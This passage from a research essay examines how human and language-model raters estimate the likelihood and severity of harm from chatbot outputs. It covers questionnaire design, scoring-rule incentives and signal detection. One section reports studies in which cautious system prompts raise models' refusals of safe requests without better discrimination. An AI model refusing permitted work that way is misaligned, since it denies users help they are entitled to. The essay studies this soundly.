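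This kind of recalibration cannot remove a severity effect. It keeps scores in the same order, so it can't turn 0.087 and 0.190 into the same number, and it treats the existing labels as correct.

### Disagreement between raters and the risk of a wrong decision

Many systems send uncertain cases to a human reviewer. Yadav argues that a case can count as uncertain either because raters disagree about the comment or because the automatic decision is likely to cause a serious mistake.

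Suppose a miss costs 5, a false alarm costs 1 and a human review costs 0.5, and treat the share of raters who call a comment toxic as the probability that it is toxic. If raters split evenly, removing the comment has an expected cost of 0.5, so a review saves nothing. If one rater in six calls it toxic, leaving it up and removing it both have an expected cost of 0.83, so a review saves 0.33. A review can therefore save more on a comment that most raters agree about than on one that splits them evenly.

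Yadav tested this with 142,658 online comments and an inexpensive commercial model that answers yes/no questions with probabilities. The model's confidence in its main answer did not help find the comments that people disagreed about, scoring 0.46 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Asking the model about six kinds of toxicity, such as threats and insults, and measuring its uncertainty across them raised the score to 0.75. But when the aim was to reduce costs, the model's confidence in its main answer worked well, and the six questions did no better than choosing comments at random.

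Choosing comments by the model's confidence worked partly by luck. The model was so overconfident that when it predicted 50%, only 24% of raters objected, which was close to the best threshold of about 17%. After Yadav corrected the probabilities, choosing the comments closest to 50% was slightly worse than choosing at random. Yadav recommends that anyone with calibrated probabilities calculate the expected cost of each decision directly. The six questions also lost almost all their advantage on a second dataset, which covered hate speech, so that advantage may not carry over to other labels.

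Blending would make the two meanings harder to separate. Suppose all raters think an output has a 12% chance of causing harm, but half flag outputs at 10% and half only at 20%. Half of the raters then flag this output. The labels show the greatest possible disagreement even though every rater has the same belief, and the expected cost calculation uses 50% as the probability of harm when it should use 12%.

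### Caution in the instructions

Caution can enter through a model's instructions as well as through the labels and the threshold. Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 language models the same safe and unsafe requests under different system prompts. They used signal detection theory to measure separately how well each model distinguished safe from unsafe requests and how willing it was to refuse.

The type of prompt had a much larger effect on models' willingness to refuse (partial eta squared of .29) than on their ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones (.08). Models became more willing to refuse when the prompt included explicit rules, and more willing still when it also included a default for unsure cases, but their ability to tell the requests apart did not reliably improve. For a model with average values, the figures imply that going from a vague prompt to one with a default would raise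 refusals of unsafe requests from about 75% to 80%, and refusals of safe ones from about 5% to 6%.

So a prompt works much like a threshold. It trades one error for the other, and a developer can read it and delete it. But it is less precise, because nobody can calculate in advance which cost ratio the words "refuse if unsure" will produce. The evidence comes mainly from smaller models, because the three most advanced models in the study answered only 28 to 30 requests each.

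The study examined models that answer requests rather than label them. But its result suggests that when teams use language models as raters, a cautious prompt will probably produce more flags without improving their quality.

### Language models as raters

Companies increasingly use language models to produce harm labels. A model doesn't face the personal consequences of a miss that a human rater does, but it might still show a severity effect because it learned from text written by people. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how language models express doubt, includes the finding that probability words suggest a higher likelihood to people when the outcome is worse. Further training on people's harm labels could add whatever caution those labels contain.

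Nobody seems to have tested this by giving a language model the same evidence and changing only the severity of the harm, and the closest experiments vary something else.

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked models hard exam questions and let them decline to answer. They told the models the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 0.1 to 100 points. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. As the penalty rose, the models' stated confidence barely changed, and they still answered almost every question.

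This is decent evidence against the kind of shading Weber described, since a rater who shades should change the number when the penalties for errors change. But the models were rating their own answers, and an abstract penalty in points is very different from a description of liver failure. A severity effect could also come from associations in the training text, without any weighing of consequences.

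When Wang and colleagues applied the correct threshold to each model's stated confidence themselves, instead of leaving the model to account for the penalty, results improved for every model they tested on the hardest exam. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, went from −0.52 to −0.17 on a scale of average points adjusted for the size of the penalty.

Newer models still account unevenly for the damage a wrong answer would do. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 15,000 questions its own penalty for a wrong answer. Language models estimated these penalties by picking, from sets of four questions, the ones where a failure would do the most and the least damage. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly and Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 62%, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower overall because it answered many questions it should have declined. The benchmark's design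 is a good template for harm labels because it keeps the estimate of how bad an error would be separate from the estimate of how likely it is.

In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked 16 models for the chance of success and, separately, the chance of failure in 60 everyday situations. They describe 14 of the models as optimistic and two as pessimistic, but their measure adds the two answers and subtracts 100. A model that gives success 70% and failure 15% scores −15, which counts as pessimism. A positive score shows that a model's two answers add up to more than 100%, but not whether the model overstates or understates harm.

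A more useful result comes from one of their control tests, in which every model repeated the odds stated in the scenario. The forecasters in Southeast Asia had also received the probability, but many still changed it when the weather was severe. A test of language models that only supplies an exact figure will therefore probably show no effect of severity.

Studies of language models as raters also disagree about the direction of their errors:

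- Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, found that one small model, Zephyr, missed 73% of offensive tweets, while another, Mistral, labelled 60% of harmless tweets as hate speech. Telling the models to consider safety and avoid harm did not fix these errors consistently.
- In *Rating the Raters* (2026), every language model was readier than the median human rater to call comments hateful.
- In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), five models gave cybersecurity risks lower ratings than human experts did.

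None of these results shows a severity effect, because a model can be too lenient overall and still inflate its judgments of the gravest cases. Totals can also mislead. In Kotte's example, Zephyr labelled exactly the right share of tweets as hate speech (43%), but only because its many misses and false alarms cancelled out.

Using several models may not help much. In *StereoTales* (2026), language models typically agreed with one another more than people did about the harmfulness of 1,580 stereotypes. The models may be better raters, or they may have learned the same biases from similar text. If they share a severity effect, averaging their ratings would not remove it.

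The wording of an output could also inflate a model's labels. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models assign higher probabilities than people do to both positive and negative probability phrases. A model that reads "side effects are unlikely" in a chatbot's answer might therefore start from too high a probability, even if the side effects are mild.

A direct test would give the same hay fever scenarios, in which the user either stays at home or drives a bus, to a chat model and to the same model before its instruction training. This would be far cheaper than the test on human raters. Cho and Koshiyama compared eleven such pairs and found that instruction training moved their measure by 3 to 54 points. If only the chat model gives the bus driver a higher chance of drowsiness than the user at home, the likely cause is instruction training, which often includes people's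 ratings. If both models do, the effect was probably already in the text they learned from.

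## Asking about probability and severity separately

A labelling team that suspects its raters of blending probability and severity can ask them separately how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Researchers who evaluate medical chatbots have asked both questions since at least 2023.

Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, had nine clinicians judge answers to 140 health questions. Some answers came from other clinicians and the rest from two Google models, and the judges didn't know which were which. They rated the extent of possible harm and its likelihood separately. *Assessing The Potential Of Mid-Sized Language Models For Clinical QA* (2024) cut the 2023 study's rating framework from twelve dimensions to six but kept both harm ratings. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare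 vignettes*, a recent study from Kenya, also scores extent and likelihood separately.

Raters' judgments of probability and severity can be very similar. In *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023), physicians compared answers from Google's Med-PaLM 2 with other physicians' answers to 1,066 questions. They thought the physician's answer could do greater harm in 41.8% of cases and was more likely to do harm in 44.5%. They thought the same of Med-PaLM 2's answer in 6.4% and 6.7% of cases.

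A bad answer may well be worse in both respects, but the physicians may also have formed one overall impression and reported it twice. It's impossible to tell which from totals like these. Another result from the same paper suggests that raters can judge the two separately at least sometimes. On questions about health equity, they saw no possible harm in 76.4% of Med-PaLM 2's answers but a low likelihood of harm in 91.3%, so they thought harm was possible but unlikely for at least 14.9% of the answers.

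### A language model that rates both

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) studied whether advice that is safe for most people is also safe for vulnerable ones. They put 48 questions about health and money to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary users with low, medium or high vulnerability.

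OpenAI's o3 then rated every answer twice, once without a profile and once with one. Each time it scored the likelihood of harm, the severity of harm and the adequacy of the answer's safeguards, each from 1 to 7. It combined these into a safety score from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). No human experts checked the ratings.

For highly vulnerable users, the safety score fell by about two points when o3 was given the profile. The score for GPT-5's health advice, for example, dropped from 5.08 to 3.03. One profile described a 17-year-old recovering from anorexia, and the question was how to lose weight without a gym. The chatbot recommended eating a bit less and weighing oneself once or twice a week, which is reasonable advice for many people but dangerous for her.

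In a second study, the researchers added up to five facts about the user to the question so the chatbot could consider them. With the five most relevant facts, the average gap for highly vulnerable users shrank to between 0.7 and 1.4 points.

Some of the gap may come from the instructions. When o3 had a profile, the instructions allowed it to score a highly vulnerable user one point lower than the ordinary rules suggested. That could account for up to half of the original two-point drop and most of what remained in the second study. The main results also use the combined safety score, so they don't show how much of the drop came from likelihood and how much from severity.

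The examples on the likelihood scale are a bigger problem for reusing the scale with human raters. Without a profile, the example for the top score is advice to stop taking prescribed medication immediately, and the example for 5 is advice to confront an abusive partner alone. Both involve harm that is severe as well as likely, whereas the example for 2 is a cautious action with a minor oversight. A rater who looks for the closest example will tend to give more severe outputs higher likelihood scores.

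When a profile is included, the example for a rating of 6 is "recommending high-risk action to highly vulnerable person". Vulnerability belongs on a likelihood scale when it makes harm more likely, as the girl's history of anorexia does. But a vulnerable person may also suffer more from the same event, and "high-risk" doesn't necessarily mean likely.

### Splitting harm into more parts

*SAFETYANALYST* (Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) split the consequences of answering a prompt into individual effects on individual groups of people. Language models labelled each effect's likelihood as low (under 30%), medium (30% to 70%) or high (over 70%), along with its severity and whether it would be immediate. A formula multiplies the weights for each effect's labels and adds up the results, with benefits counting against harms.

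The team fitted the weights to 500 prompts that already had safe or unsafe labels. Low-likelihood effects ended up with almost no weight, and all levels of severity above "minor" counted equally. Under those weights, a 10% chance of liver failure would hardly matter. Kempermann and colleagues gave o3 scoring rules that instead give priority to severity. Before any allowance for safeguards, a severity of 6 or 7 makes an answer unsafe, however unlikely the harm. Both systems record likelihood and severity separately, so a developer who dislikes either rule can change it without relabelling anything, which isn't possible with the single grade that Yuan and colleagues used.

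Li, Pyatkin and colleagues also had 126 online workers check samples of the labels. For harms, the workers considered 73% of the final model's likelihood labels and 70% of its severity labels reasonable. Approving a label is easier than producing one, and the workers saw the likelihood and severity labels side by side. But the severity question helpfully began "If the harmful effect did occur", so that workers would set likelihood aside. The severity scale is less carefully worded, as its top level includes harm that is "imminently threatening", even though immediacy has its own label.

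Splitting the judgment may also help raters agree. In *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), three doctoral candidates judged each chatbot answer to 173 dangerous scientific questions. They scored how executable the answer was and how much new risk it added beyond public knowledge, each from 1 to 4, and then gave an overall harm score from 1 to 5. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.81 for executability and 0.77 for new risk, but 0.57 for overall harm.

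The benchmark's final score also includes the severity of the question, H, on a scale from 1 to 5. If the chatbot doesn't refuse, the score is:

H × (executability + new risk) / 8

A vague answer to the most serious kind of question scores 5 × (1 + 1) / 8 = 1.25, while a complete, novel answer to a milder question scores 2 × (4 + 4) / 8 = 2. The two response scales are not probabilities, but both describe things that make misuse more likely to succeed.

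The higher agreement may be due more to definitions than to splitting. The levels of executability and new risk came with descriptions, such as an action chain that is "mostly complete", while the levels of overall harm had only labels like "moderate harm". In *DisaBench*, splitting didn't improve agreement: annotators reached 0.63 on the harmfulness of prompts but only 0.43 to 0.56 on different aspects of severity. High agreement also wouldn't rule out inflation, since raters who all inflate likelihood by the same amount would still agree.

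SciHazard's parts aren't completely separate either. A question with a purely defensive purpose gets the lowest severity level even if it concerns a deadly pathogen, so severity partly reflects intent. The top level of new risk can apply to an answer that lets someone automate attacks on a massive scale, and scale is partly a matter of severity.

### Why a second scale may not be enough

A separate severity scale helps raters who had no other way to express concern, but not those who are frightened, want the output blocked, or have come to believe that the harm is more likely. Many of the weather forecasters in Southeast Asia blended probability and severity even when they had a separate axis for severity.

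Several changes to the questions could remove more of the blending. No one seems to have tested them directly on raters of AI outputs, so support for each comes from theory and from the experiments with other people.

### Defining the event and counting people

Defining the event precisely stops raters from reading "How likely is this answer to cause harm?" as a question about policy or about how alarming the output is. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, give an example in which a weather service issues a warning if and only if there is at least a 10% chance of a gust above 90 km/h. Two forecasters can disagree about that chance, but they are both judging the same event.

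The definition of the event can easily reintroduce severity by accident. If the event is "the user needs hospital treatment", the liver advice should get a higher probability than the stomach advice, because few people go to hospital with an upset stomach. The form should instead name the particular harm for each output. Somebody then has to identify that harm before the rater starts, and an output with several possible harms needs several questions.

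The definition should also specify whether the people at risk are everyone who reads the advice or only those who follow it. If 40% of readers follow it and 25% of those get hurt, the probability of harm is 25% for followers but 0.4 × 0.25 = 10% for all readers. If a rater estimates one of these probabilities and an engineer interprets it as the other, the error can be much larger than the severity effect in the orchard studies.

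Asking for a count out of 1,000 users makes the group explicit and avoids words like "likely", which people interpret differently for grave and mild events. It also captures differences that broad categories hide. SafetyAnalyst classes both a 3% chance and a 29% chance as "low", but as counts they would be 30 and 290 users.

Raters will guard against a miss even when the question uses a precise event and a number, as they did in the orchard studies. A count could even make this worse if "100 people with liver failure" frightens raters more than "10%". Very rare harms also need a group larger than 1,000, because one person in 1,000 is already 0.1%.

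### Hiding the consequence

A rater who doesn't know how bad a harm would be can't adjust a probability estimate for it. One group of raters could therefore estimate the probability of a reaction identified only by a neutral name, such as "Reaction A", while another group learns what the reaction is and judges how bad it would be for someone who has it. This should remove the effects of fear, regret and the difference in harm between a miss and a false alarm, since all three depend on knowing how bad the reaction is.

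The orchard studies offer some support for hiding the stakes from raters, because people who thought the bad apples were only sour gave lower estimates from the same evidence. But those people still overestimated the chance when few trees were bad, so hiding the stakes wouldn't make raters accurate in general.

The form can't hide the consequence from raters when the output reveals it, for example by telling the user not to worry about liver damage. Experts can often work out the consequence even when the output doesn't mention it. A pharmacist who reads that someone should double their dose of paracetamol knows that the danger is to the liver, whatever the form calls it. Other raters may guess, and a rater who imagines something worse than the actual consequence could inflate their probability estimate for a mild harm.

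The rater may also need the hidden information. Nobody can use medical knowledge to estimate the chance of Reaction A without knowing what it is, so the form has to include evidence about how often it happens. If there is no such evidence, raters could estimate only how many users would follow the advice, and a specialist could estimate how likely those users are to have the reaction. The specialist would know how severe the reaction is, which could still influence the second estimate, but the team would know that the influence was limited to that part.

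When raters judge likelihood, the form should hide only the consequence. The 17-year-old's history of anorexia makes the weight-loss advice more likely to hurt her and would make any harm worse. Leaving her history out of the form would keep severity from influencing the likelihood rating, but it would also make the rating wrong.

### Ranges and other people's thresholds

In the earlier model of linear costs, a cautious rater reports a high value from the range they consider plausible. If the form asks for that range as well as a best estimate, the rater can express caution through the range instead of raising the estimate. A rater with the Beta(2,18) belief could write that the true count is probably between 28 and 190 out of 1,000, and give 100 as a best estimate. The form should explain that "best estimate" means the average.

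A range also makes some inflated estimates easier to spot. If the same rater writes 190 as a best estimate, it is at the very top of their own range. But a rater can shift the whole range upwards, or make it too narrow to be informative. Raters who think only "about 10%" may invent a range because the form requires one.

Another approach is to tell raters that someone else will decide what to block and will take severity into account, which removes a reason to use their probability ratings to influence the decision. The weather rule in Taggart and Wilke works this way. The forecaster supplies the probability and the 10% threshold is already fixed, so the forecaster doesn't need to weigh a missed gust against a needless warning.

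The evidence for this approach is mixed, because laboratory results conflict on whether people inflate their estimates only when a decision depends on them. If the inflation happens because grave outcomes attract more attention, telling raters about the threshold won't reduce it. Raters may also not believe what they are told, especially if their employer punishes misses more than false alarms. The team should keep the threshold's exact value secret so that raters can't aim just above it.

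### A questionnaire for the two pieces of advice

The following forms combine these ideas. Suppose both pieces of advice are about how to take a medicine, and both come with the same evidence sheet, which states that between 10% and 40% of people who follow such advice get the reaction.

The probability panel sees the chatbot's reply, the evidence sheet and this form:

> Some people who follow this reply will get a reaction, which we call Reaction A. Another team will consider how bad Reaction A is when deciding which replies to block, so please leave its severity out of your answers.
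>
> 1. Out of 1,000 adults who receive this reply, how many will follow it?
> 2. Out of 1,000 adults who follow it, how many will get Reaction A within 30 days as a result? Give the average you would expect over many such groups.
> 3. Give a low number and a high number for question 2. There should be a one-in-ten chance that the true count is below the low number, and a one-in-ten chance that it is above the high number.
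> 4. What do you think Reaction A is? Write "no idea" if you don't know.

The severity panel sees neither the reply nor any information about likelihood. Its members get one question, with the reaction filled in:

> 5. An adult has developed liver failure. Count a one-day upset stomach as 1. How many people would each need to have a one-day upset stomach for the total to be as bad as this?

If the probability panel answers 400 and 250 for both pieces of advice, the chance that a reader gets hurt is 0.4 × 0.25 = 10% in each case. If the severity panel answers 1 for the stomach upset and 1,000 for liver failure, the expected harms are 0.1 and 100, as in the original example. The expected harm from the liver advice is a thousand times greater, entirely because of the severity answers.

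Question 4 measures how often the concealment failed. It is asked last because asking earlier would encourage people to guess. Question 5 is the weakest because people will disagree widely about how many stomach upsets equal one liver failure. This disagreement is about values, and a company may prefer to settle it with its own written scale.

### Finding the leakage that remains

To see whether severity would still affect the probability panel, the team can make a second version of each form that names the reaction. Raters get one version or the other at random, and everything else stays the same. The average answers to question 2 might look like this (the numbers are invented):

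| | Reaction hidden | Reaction named | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stomach advice | 250 | 256 | +6 |
| Liver advice | 252 | 291 | +39 |

Naming any reaction may make it easier to imagine and so raise the estimate a little, which would explain the rise of 6 in 1,000. The estimate for the liver advice rises by 39, which is 33 more, so the leakage is 33 in 1,000, or 3.3 percentage points. If the estimates in both rows had risen by 39, the cause would be naming the reaction, not its severity.

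This comparison probably understates the leakage. Raters who see the words "liver failure" may remember that it is rare and lower their estimates, despite the evidence sheet. The earlier hay fever scenario avoids this because the event is drowsiness in every version, and the form would either include or omit the fact that the user is about to drive a bus.

The ranges from question 3 can suggest where the leakage comes from. If naming the liver raises the best estimate but not the range, raters are probably reporting a higher number than they believe. If the whole range moves up, they may believe the reaction is more common, although they could also be inflating all three numbers.

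Raters' beliefs about how likely a harm is can also affect how severe they judge it to be. To check, the team could tell some of the severity panel that the reaction is common and others that it is rare. The two groups should give the same answers to question 5, because the person in the question already has the reaction.

Detecting a leakage of 3 percentage points with 80% power takes about 780 answers for each of the four combinations, or roughly 3,100 in total, if individual answers have a standard deviation of 15 points. A project with 60,000 labels could collect them by making about one form in twenty a matched form and spreading the matched forms over many different outputs. It would need more answers if leakage varied widely between raters or outputs.

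## Incentives and statistical corrections

Even with a careful questionnaire, severity will probably have some influence on raters' likelihood answers. A labelling team can then try paying raters for accuracy, or collect the labels and correct them later. Both approaches require independent evidence to compare the labels with, which is hard to get for harm.

### Paying for the true belief

A scoring rule is a formula that sets a person's pay from the probability they stated and what then happened. It is proper if people who want the highest average pay do best by stating what they believe.

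The most common proper rule is the quadratic rule. Suppose a rater believes the chance of harm is *p*, reports *r*, and can earn a bonus of up to $1. The bonus is 1 − (1 − *r*)² if harm occurs and 1 − *r*² if it doesn't. On average, the rater expects:

*p*[1 − (1 − *r*)²] + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*²) = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)²

Only the last term depends on the report. It is zero when *r* = *p*, and any other report lowers the expected bonus.

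However, overstating the probability lowers the rater's expected payment only slightly. A rater who believes 10% and reports 19%, like the cautious rater in the linear example, loses 0.09² of a dollar, or less than one cent. A rater who is worried about a user's liver may willingly accept that loss.

### When the rater has something else at stake

The proof assumes that raters care only about their average bonus. Kadane and Winkler dropped that assumption in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (1988, reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld 1999). If an extra dollar is always worth the same to a rater, a stake in the event doesn't change which report is best for them, because a rater who will lose $1,000 if someone gets hurt will lose it whatever they report. But people usually value an extra dollar more when they have less money, and in that case the stake does change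 which report is best.

Suppose a rater would lose their job if the harm occurred, so that a small bonus would be worth *k* times as much to them in that case. Under the quadratic rule, their best report is:

*kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*)

If *p* is 10% and *k* is 2, the rater reports 18%. The bonus has become a kind of insurance, and a higher report buys more of it. (The formula is the same as the earlier one for squared costs measured against the outcome, with *k* as the cost ratio.)

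Making the bonus tiny does not help. The statistician Bruno de Finetti had argued that small payments make this kind of distortion negligible. *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation* (Kadane and Winkler, 1987) showed that this holds only if the person's other wealth is independent of the event.

Few raters' finances depend on whether one user gets hurt, but raters are more likely to have a stake in whether an output is blocked. In the earlier example of a system that blocks outputs above 20%, a rater who believes the probability is 10% can get the liver advice blocked by giving up about one cent (0.1² of a dollar). Anyone who would pay more than that to protect users has a reason to exaggerate, even if every dollar is worth the same to them. Deterring a rater who would pay $1 would require a maximum bonus of $100 per label.

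Payment schemes often assume that raters' reports don't depend on the harm a miss would cause. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) assumes that people care about their reports only because the reports affect their payment, although one of its examples is judging whether an image is violent.

### Loss aversion under the quadratic rule

Offerman and Palley (2015), in *Lossed in translation*, modelled how loss-averse people report under the quadratic rule. They scaled the rule so that a report of 50% always scores zero, while any other report risks a negative score. In their model, people expect a certain score, and falling short of it counts λ times as much as beating it.

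Someone with a λ of 2.4 weighs shortfalls 2.4 times as heavily as gains. When this person believes an event has a 70% chance, an honest report scores 0.64 if the event happens and −0.96 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.16. With the extra weight on shortfalls, the honest report is worth −0.24 to them, so they prefer to report 50%, which always scores zero.

In the simplest version of the model, everyone whose belief lies between 1/(1 + λ) and λ/(1 + λ) reports 50%. People with lower beliefs report:

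λ*p* / (λ*p* + 1 − *p*)

With the average λ of 1.955 from the meta-analysis by Brown and colleagues, every belief from 34% to 66% becomes 50%. A belief of 10% becomes 18%, and a belief of 90% becomes 82%.

Fear of a miss may push harm estimates up, while loss aversion over pay pushes them towards 50%. Below 50%, where most harm probabilities lie, both effects raise estimates, so a bonus meant to correct inflated labels could inflate them further. We can still distinguish the two effects, because loss aversion over pay should affect estimates for the stomach advice and the liver advice equally, and it should lower estimates above 50%, where fear of a miss would still raise them.

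A quadratic bonus could also make an existing severity effect look bigger. If severity has already raised a rater's belief about the liver advice from 10% to 13%, the model predicts reports of 18% and 23%, so a three-point gap in beliefs becomes a gap of nearly five points in reports.

Offerman and Palley propose dividing all negative scores by a number, L. In the simplest version, setting L equal to λ makes honest reporting optimal again. When they also accounted for people misjudging probabilities and growing less sensitive to larger amounts, published estimates for the general population gave an L of 3.7.

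The experiment involved 183 students in Amsterdam. In each of 20 rounds, they stated the probability that a random whole number from 0 to 100 would be at or below a given limit. One round counted for payment. Under the standard rule, that round paid between €3 and €15, and a report of 50% guaranteed €12.

| Payment rule | Students | Average error (points) | Average pull towards 50% (points) | Reports of exactly 50% |
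|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard quadratic | 45 | 12.9 | 12.0 | 39.8% |
| L = 1.5 | 42 | 8.5 | 5.7 | 23.5% |
| L = 3.7 | 46 | 7.9 | −1.0 | 10.1% |
| L set for each student | 50 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 16.0% |

Honest students would have reported 50% in about one of every twenty rounds. The adjustment clearly helped, although the average errors at L = 1.5 and L = 3.7 did not differ significantly. Setting L separately for each student did no better than using 3.7 for everyone, perhaps because the researchers estimated each student's λ from a single choice among coin tosses.

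The result is good, but the students could work out the right answer, and nobody got hurt if the number came up. The adjustment corrects for the fear of losing money but would not correct for the fear of missing a harm. The wrong L can also distort reports. In the simplest model, a rater with no loss aversion who believes the probability is 10% would report 3% if L is set to 3.7.

The general version of the rule allows a safe report other than 50%. A team that expects most harms to have a probability near 10% could make 10% the safe report, but nervous raters would then have a reason to write 10% for everything.

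### Paying in lottery chances

Another way to deal with raters' attitudes to money is to let their reports determine their chance of winning a fixed prize. In *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, Hossain and Okui (2013) apply this idea to scoring rules. With the quadratic version, a rater who reports *r* wins the prize with probability 1 − (1 − *r*)² if the event happens and 1 − *r*² if it doesn't. The algebra is the same as before, but the rule now only assumes that the rater wants the best chance of winning. It did better than the ordinary quadratic rule in early experiments and became popular.

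People often misreport probabilities when they see the details of a payment rule that rewards accuracy. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, told students the probability that a computer had picked a red urn and asked them to report it for a chance to win $8. All the students heard that accurate reports gave them the best chance of winning. Among those who also saw the exact chances of winning attached to each report, 41.5% of reports were wrong, compared with 21.7% among those who didn't.

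When the correct answer was not 50%, seeing the chances of winning raised the error rate from 20.3% to 52.8%, and wrong reports tended to move towards 50%. Here too, honest reporting improves the chance of winning only slightly. Someone who believes an event is 80% likely has an 84% chance of winning if they report 80% and an 83% chance if they report 70%. Reporting 50% gives a 75% chance whether or not the event happens, and some students wrote afterwards that they had chosen it for that reason.

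A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. Among students who started without the details and learned them through feedback, wrong reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

These results also raise a doubt about Offerman and Palley's explanation. With a single prize, loss aversion over different amounts of money should not affect reports, yet they still moved towards the middle. Danz and colleagues found no link between students' risk aversion and their errors, but did not measure loss aversion separately. Some of the shift may come from a preference for hedging, or from difficulty combining two probabilities.

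The lottery rule has done no better in online studies. *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (2021) found no difference in average accuracy between the lottery rule and a flat fee when people reported probabilities they had been given. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) found that the lottery rule took more time and effort and produced larger errors than simply asking.

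Lottery payments also don't remove the rater's other stakes. Kadane and Winkler showed that, for people to whom an extra dollar isn't always worth the same, eliciting probabilities with lotteries works only if they have no other stake in the event. For most labelling teams, paying a flat fee and simply asking for the most accurate estimate seems better.

### Scoring without an outcome

Applying any of these rules requires knowing whether the harm happened, and a labelling team seldom finds out. This is a more serious obstacle than any aspect of raters' psychology.

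The team doesn't need to check every outcome. Lehmann (2024) points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty if there is only some chance that the answer will be checked. But the average penalty for exaggerating shrinks with that chance. If the team checks one label in ten, raising a report from 10% to 20% costs the rater a tenth of a cent on average, unless the team increases the bonus to compensate.

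The checks also have to be independent of what happened. Injured users complain, and users who were fine don't write in to say so. If a team is five times as likely to learn the outcome when someone gets hurt, and scores only the cases it learns about, the best report for a 10% chance of harm is:

(5 × 0.1) / (5 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 36%

Such a team would be paying its raters to exaggerate.

**Seeded items.** The team could mix in outputs whose rate of harm it already knows, for example from a drug trial, and score raters on how close their estimates come to that rate. The items need to cover both severe and mild harms, or the team can't tell whether severity affects the answers. They also have to look like ordinary work, because a rater who recognises them can give honest estimates for them and biased ones for the rest.

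Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, worked out how many checks it takes to make careful work worthwhile for raters. The chance of a check, multiplied by what careful work adds to the expected reward on a checked item, must at least equal the pay a rater would want for the effort. If a rater would want 20 cents for judging an output properly, and doing so raises the expected reward on a checked item by $2, the team must check at least 10% of items. Checking this often gives raters a reason to make the effort, but a rater who works hard can still shade their judgments.

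Gao and colleagues' checks come from trusted evaluators, such as teaching assistants who mark a few of the essays that students grade for each other. The theory allows these evaluators to be imprecise but assumes they are unbiased. A panel of doctors may be biased. If raters earn a bonus for matching practitioners who overestimate, like those in the study by Morgan and colleagues, they will learn to overestimate too.

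The approach looks promising with a good panel. Lehmann describes an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which 1,284 people recruited online made forecasts. Some learned that they would earn the most by predicting the answers of "superforecasters", people with an excellent forecasting record. This group was about as accurate as people scored on real outcomes, and more accurate than people who earned nothing extra for accuracy. Nobody seems to have identified a comparable group with a proven record of forecasting harm from chatbot answers.

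**Other raters' answers.** The simplest substitute is to pay raters for agreeing with each other or for predicting what others will say. Lehmann gives the example of someone who recognises an Iberian lynx in a picture but writes "lynx" because everyone else will. More sophisticated schemes, called peer prediction, try to reward information that others lack. They usually assume that raters' impressions are related only through the truth. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) states this assumption explicitly. Severity violates it because every rater can see that liver failure is worse than an upset stomach.

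Gao and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. If people can observe some feature of an item with little effort, such as an essay's length, no scheme based only on their reports can guarantee that honest reporting earns the most. For harm labels, severity is a very convenient feature of this kind.

*Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) describes a popular scheme that rewards two raters for giving the same output the same label and penalises them for giving different outputs the same label. This stops them from calling everything harmful. But suppose half the outputs are grave, and both raters label all of those, and no others, as likely to cause harm. Their labels always match on the same output and match half the time on different ones, so they score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Honest raters whose labels match 80% of the time on the same output and half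 the time on different ones score only 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

Raters can end up giving false reports without conspiring. In one experiment that Lehmann reviewed, people playing a simple peer prediction game soon settled on false reports that paid better, while people on a fixed wage reported more truthfully. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 schemes for rewarding answers that nobody can check and concluded that the evidence is still too weak to recommend using them.

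### Estimating a rater's threshold

If incentives can't prevent shading, a team may be able to measure it and correct for it afterwards. For yes/no flags, the standard tool is signal detection theory, which needs a reference set of outputs that the team already knows to be harmful or safe.

Suppose two raters, Ana and Ben, each judge 100 harmful and 100 safe outputs. Ana flags 90 of the harmful ones and 30 of the safe ones. Ben flags 70 and 10. Let *z* be the function that converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so that *z*(0.9) = 1.28 and *z*(0.3) = −0.52. With H for the share of harmful outputs flagged and A for the share of safe ones, the formulas are:

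discrimination = *z*(H) − *z*(A)

threshold = −[*z*(H) + *z*(A)] / 2

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs flagged | 90% | 70% |
| Safe outputs flagged | 30% | 10% |
| Discrimination | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| Threshold | −0.38 | 0.38 |
| Chance that a flagged output is harmful | 25% | 44% |
| Chance that an unflagged output is harmful | 1.6% | 3.6% |

The raters are equally good at telling harmful outputs from safe ones, but Ana needs less evidence before she flags an output. Her threshold for flagging is a position on a scale of evidence where zero is neutral, not a probability. She may dread misses or think that harmful outputs are common, and we can't tell which from her flags.

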